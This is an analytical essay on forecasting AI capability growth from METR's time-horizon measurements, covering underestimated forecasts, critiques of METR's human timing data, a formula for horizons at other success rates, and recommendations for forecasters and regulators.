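Cotra suggests that AI agents could complete projects too long for a single agent if manager agents divided up the work and other agents each completed one part. Agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so no single agent would need to remember the whole project. However, she guesses that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring a task by how long a large team would need, which would give less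 credit for length that comes only from adding separate parts.

None of this helps when every step needs the missing skill. A negotiator has to judge the other side's reaction in each exchange, so there is no separate task to hand to a colleague.

### Forecasts that were too low

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the 50% time horizon for software at the end of the year. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March she wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

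Cotra's new guess was far above her earlier range. Going from Opus 4.5's five hours to 24 by the end of 2026 would require a doubling about every six months, while reaching 100 hours would require one about every three. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its interval was so wide. But Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest software tasks at least once, and agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

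Her mistake concerned software itself, so keeping domains separate wouldn't have prevented it. Redwood Research's essay on easily checked software projects gives a similar example. Its author expected a fourfold gap between time horizons on those projects and on METR's suite, but later estimated the gap at 20-fold. At four months per doubling, the difference between those two figures is about nine months of progress, and he thinks a gap of well over 100-fold is plausible.

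The AI Futures Project also underestimated progress. It calculated that METR's assessment of Anthropic implied AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain, but Lifland and colleagues now think their model predicted progress that was too slow.

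Forecasters who treat the software trend as irrelevant to other work can also miss fast progress in that work. Computer-use agents failed more than half of OSWorld's short tasks in mid-2025 but outperformed people on them about a year later, so their short time horizon in 2025 was not a sign of slow growth.

Slower domains could also speed up if AI automates AI research. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast in that case, even if the speed-up doesn't keep building on itself. If a domain with a 20-month doubling time sped up by that much, it would close a 50-fold gap in three to five years instead of nine. Driving and robotics might gain less because they need tests on real roads and machines. But physical work can still benefit from progress elsewhere, since general-purpose models have already improved robotics without training on the specific tasks.

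### Can METR's chart support any forecast?

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay published by Transformer, Witkin argues that the chart has too many flaws to support meaningful conclusions. He considers the messier half of METR's tasks more realistic, and no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of that half. He also identified 35 of the task families METR used and found that 11 had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

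Witkin mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited people mostly through its employees' professional networks and used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, about three per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slow work, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. Witkin also cites the five- to 18-fold gap in completion times between METR's contractors and its maintainers.

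These are good reasons to doubt the level of the horizon. METR usually replies that an error affecting every task equally would leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors are probably unequal, because experts might complete long tasks much faster than METR's sample did but very short ones only slightly faster. METR's range of task lengths would then be too wide, and growth would look too fast.

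Overestimating how long the longest tasks take could make growth look considerably faster than it is, but the corrected growth would still be fast. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the times for the longest tasks were too high by a factor of five to 18, the times for the shortest were right, and the error grew steadily in between, the true range would be 9.1 to 11 doublings. METR's doubling time since 2023 would then rise from 131 days to between 159 and 191 days.

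Another of Witkin's examples, however, implies that growth was faster than METR reported. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look longer than they are, so the true range of task lengths would be wider.

In his January note, Kwa accepts much of the criticism about precision. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he writes that he has "no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work AI can take over, because each remaining failure may be more complicated and need more human work.

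Kwa still defends the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the original study's forecast of a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030, but that date may now be too late. A model in May 2026 had a 16-hour horizon, 3.4 doublings short of a one-month horizon. At four months per doubling, closing that gap would take about 14 months.

Kwa has the better argument about growth within METR's tasks, since the trend would still be exponential and fast even if the human times had large errors. Witkin is right that the chart doesn't show what people in general can do in a given time. Neither of them shows how fast AI is improving at other work. A reader who replied to Witkin cited METR's comparison of nine benchmarks as evidence that the trend holds beyond software, but many of the human times in that comparison were rough estimates.

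### What forecasters and regulators can do

Forecasters and regulators should ask for a separate time horizon and doubling time for each domain, left blank where nobody has measured them. Officials can then see where they need to commission tests, which they could miss if the software figures were used to fill the gaps. Where success hardly depends on how long a task is, as in much professional work, developers should report the share of tasks completed instead of a horizon.

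Each horizon should come with several success rates, because Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at 98% or more. METR (2026) gives a formula for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope measured with natural logarithms. If β is 0.87, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 98% horizon of about 11 minutes.

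The formula gives a precise answer even when the data don't support one. Moss estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's curve leaves out how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. Kwa thinks measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. A model with a true 99% success rate would fail only about three tasks in each band, so a few broken tasks would ruin the estimate. Developers should publish the actual success rate in each band alongside the fitted horizon.

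Evaluators should also publish a sample of the tasks and report how many tasks there are at each length, how many people attempted them and which human times are estimates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. If a model solves half of 14 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 13 percentage points. The topics were also public, and many were in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas in which AI companies were already training models. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the choice of curve, but this doesn't answer the concern about topics. Evaluators could show examples and keep most tasks private.

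A large jump in hours can come from a modest rise in the share of tasks solved, so the original scores would help readers judge how much improvement a longer horizon represents. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that if the horizon measured ability directly, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress combined.

Regulators should act before full automation. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. Under Kwa's formula, automating half the tasks doubles the speed of the work. A regulator could require companies to report when measured speed-up reaches set levels, and to test separately the skills in which AI is improving more slowly.

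Forecasts should also be specific enough to be proved wrong. Cotra had published a median, a range and a deadline, so she could see within two months that her forecast was too low. Someone who expects the software trend not to carry over to accounting or nursing could likewise name a set of tasks and a success rate that AI will not reach by a given date.
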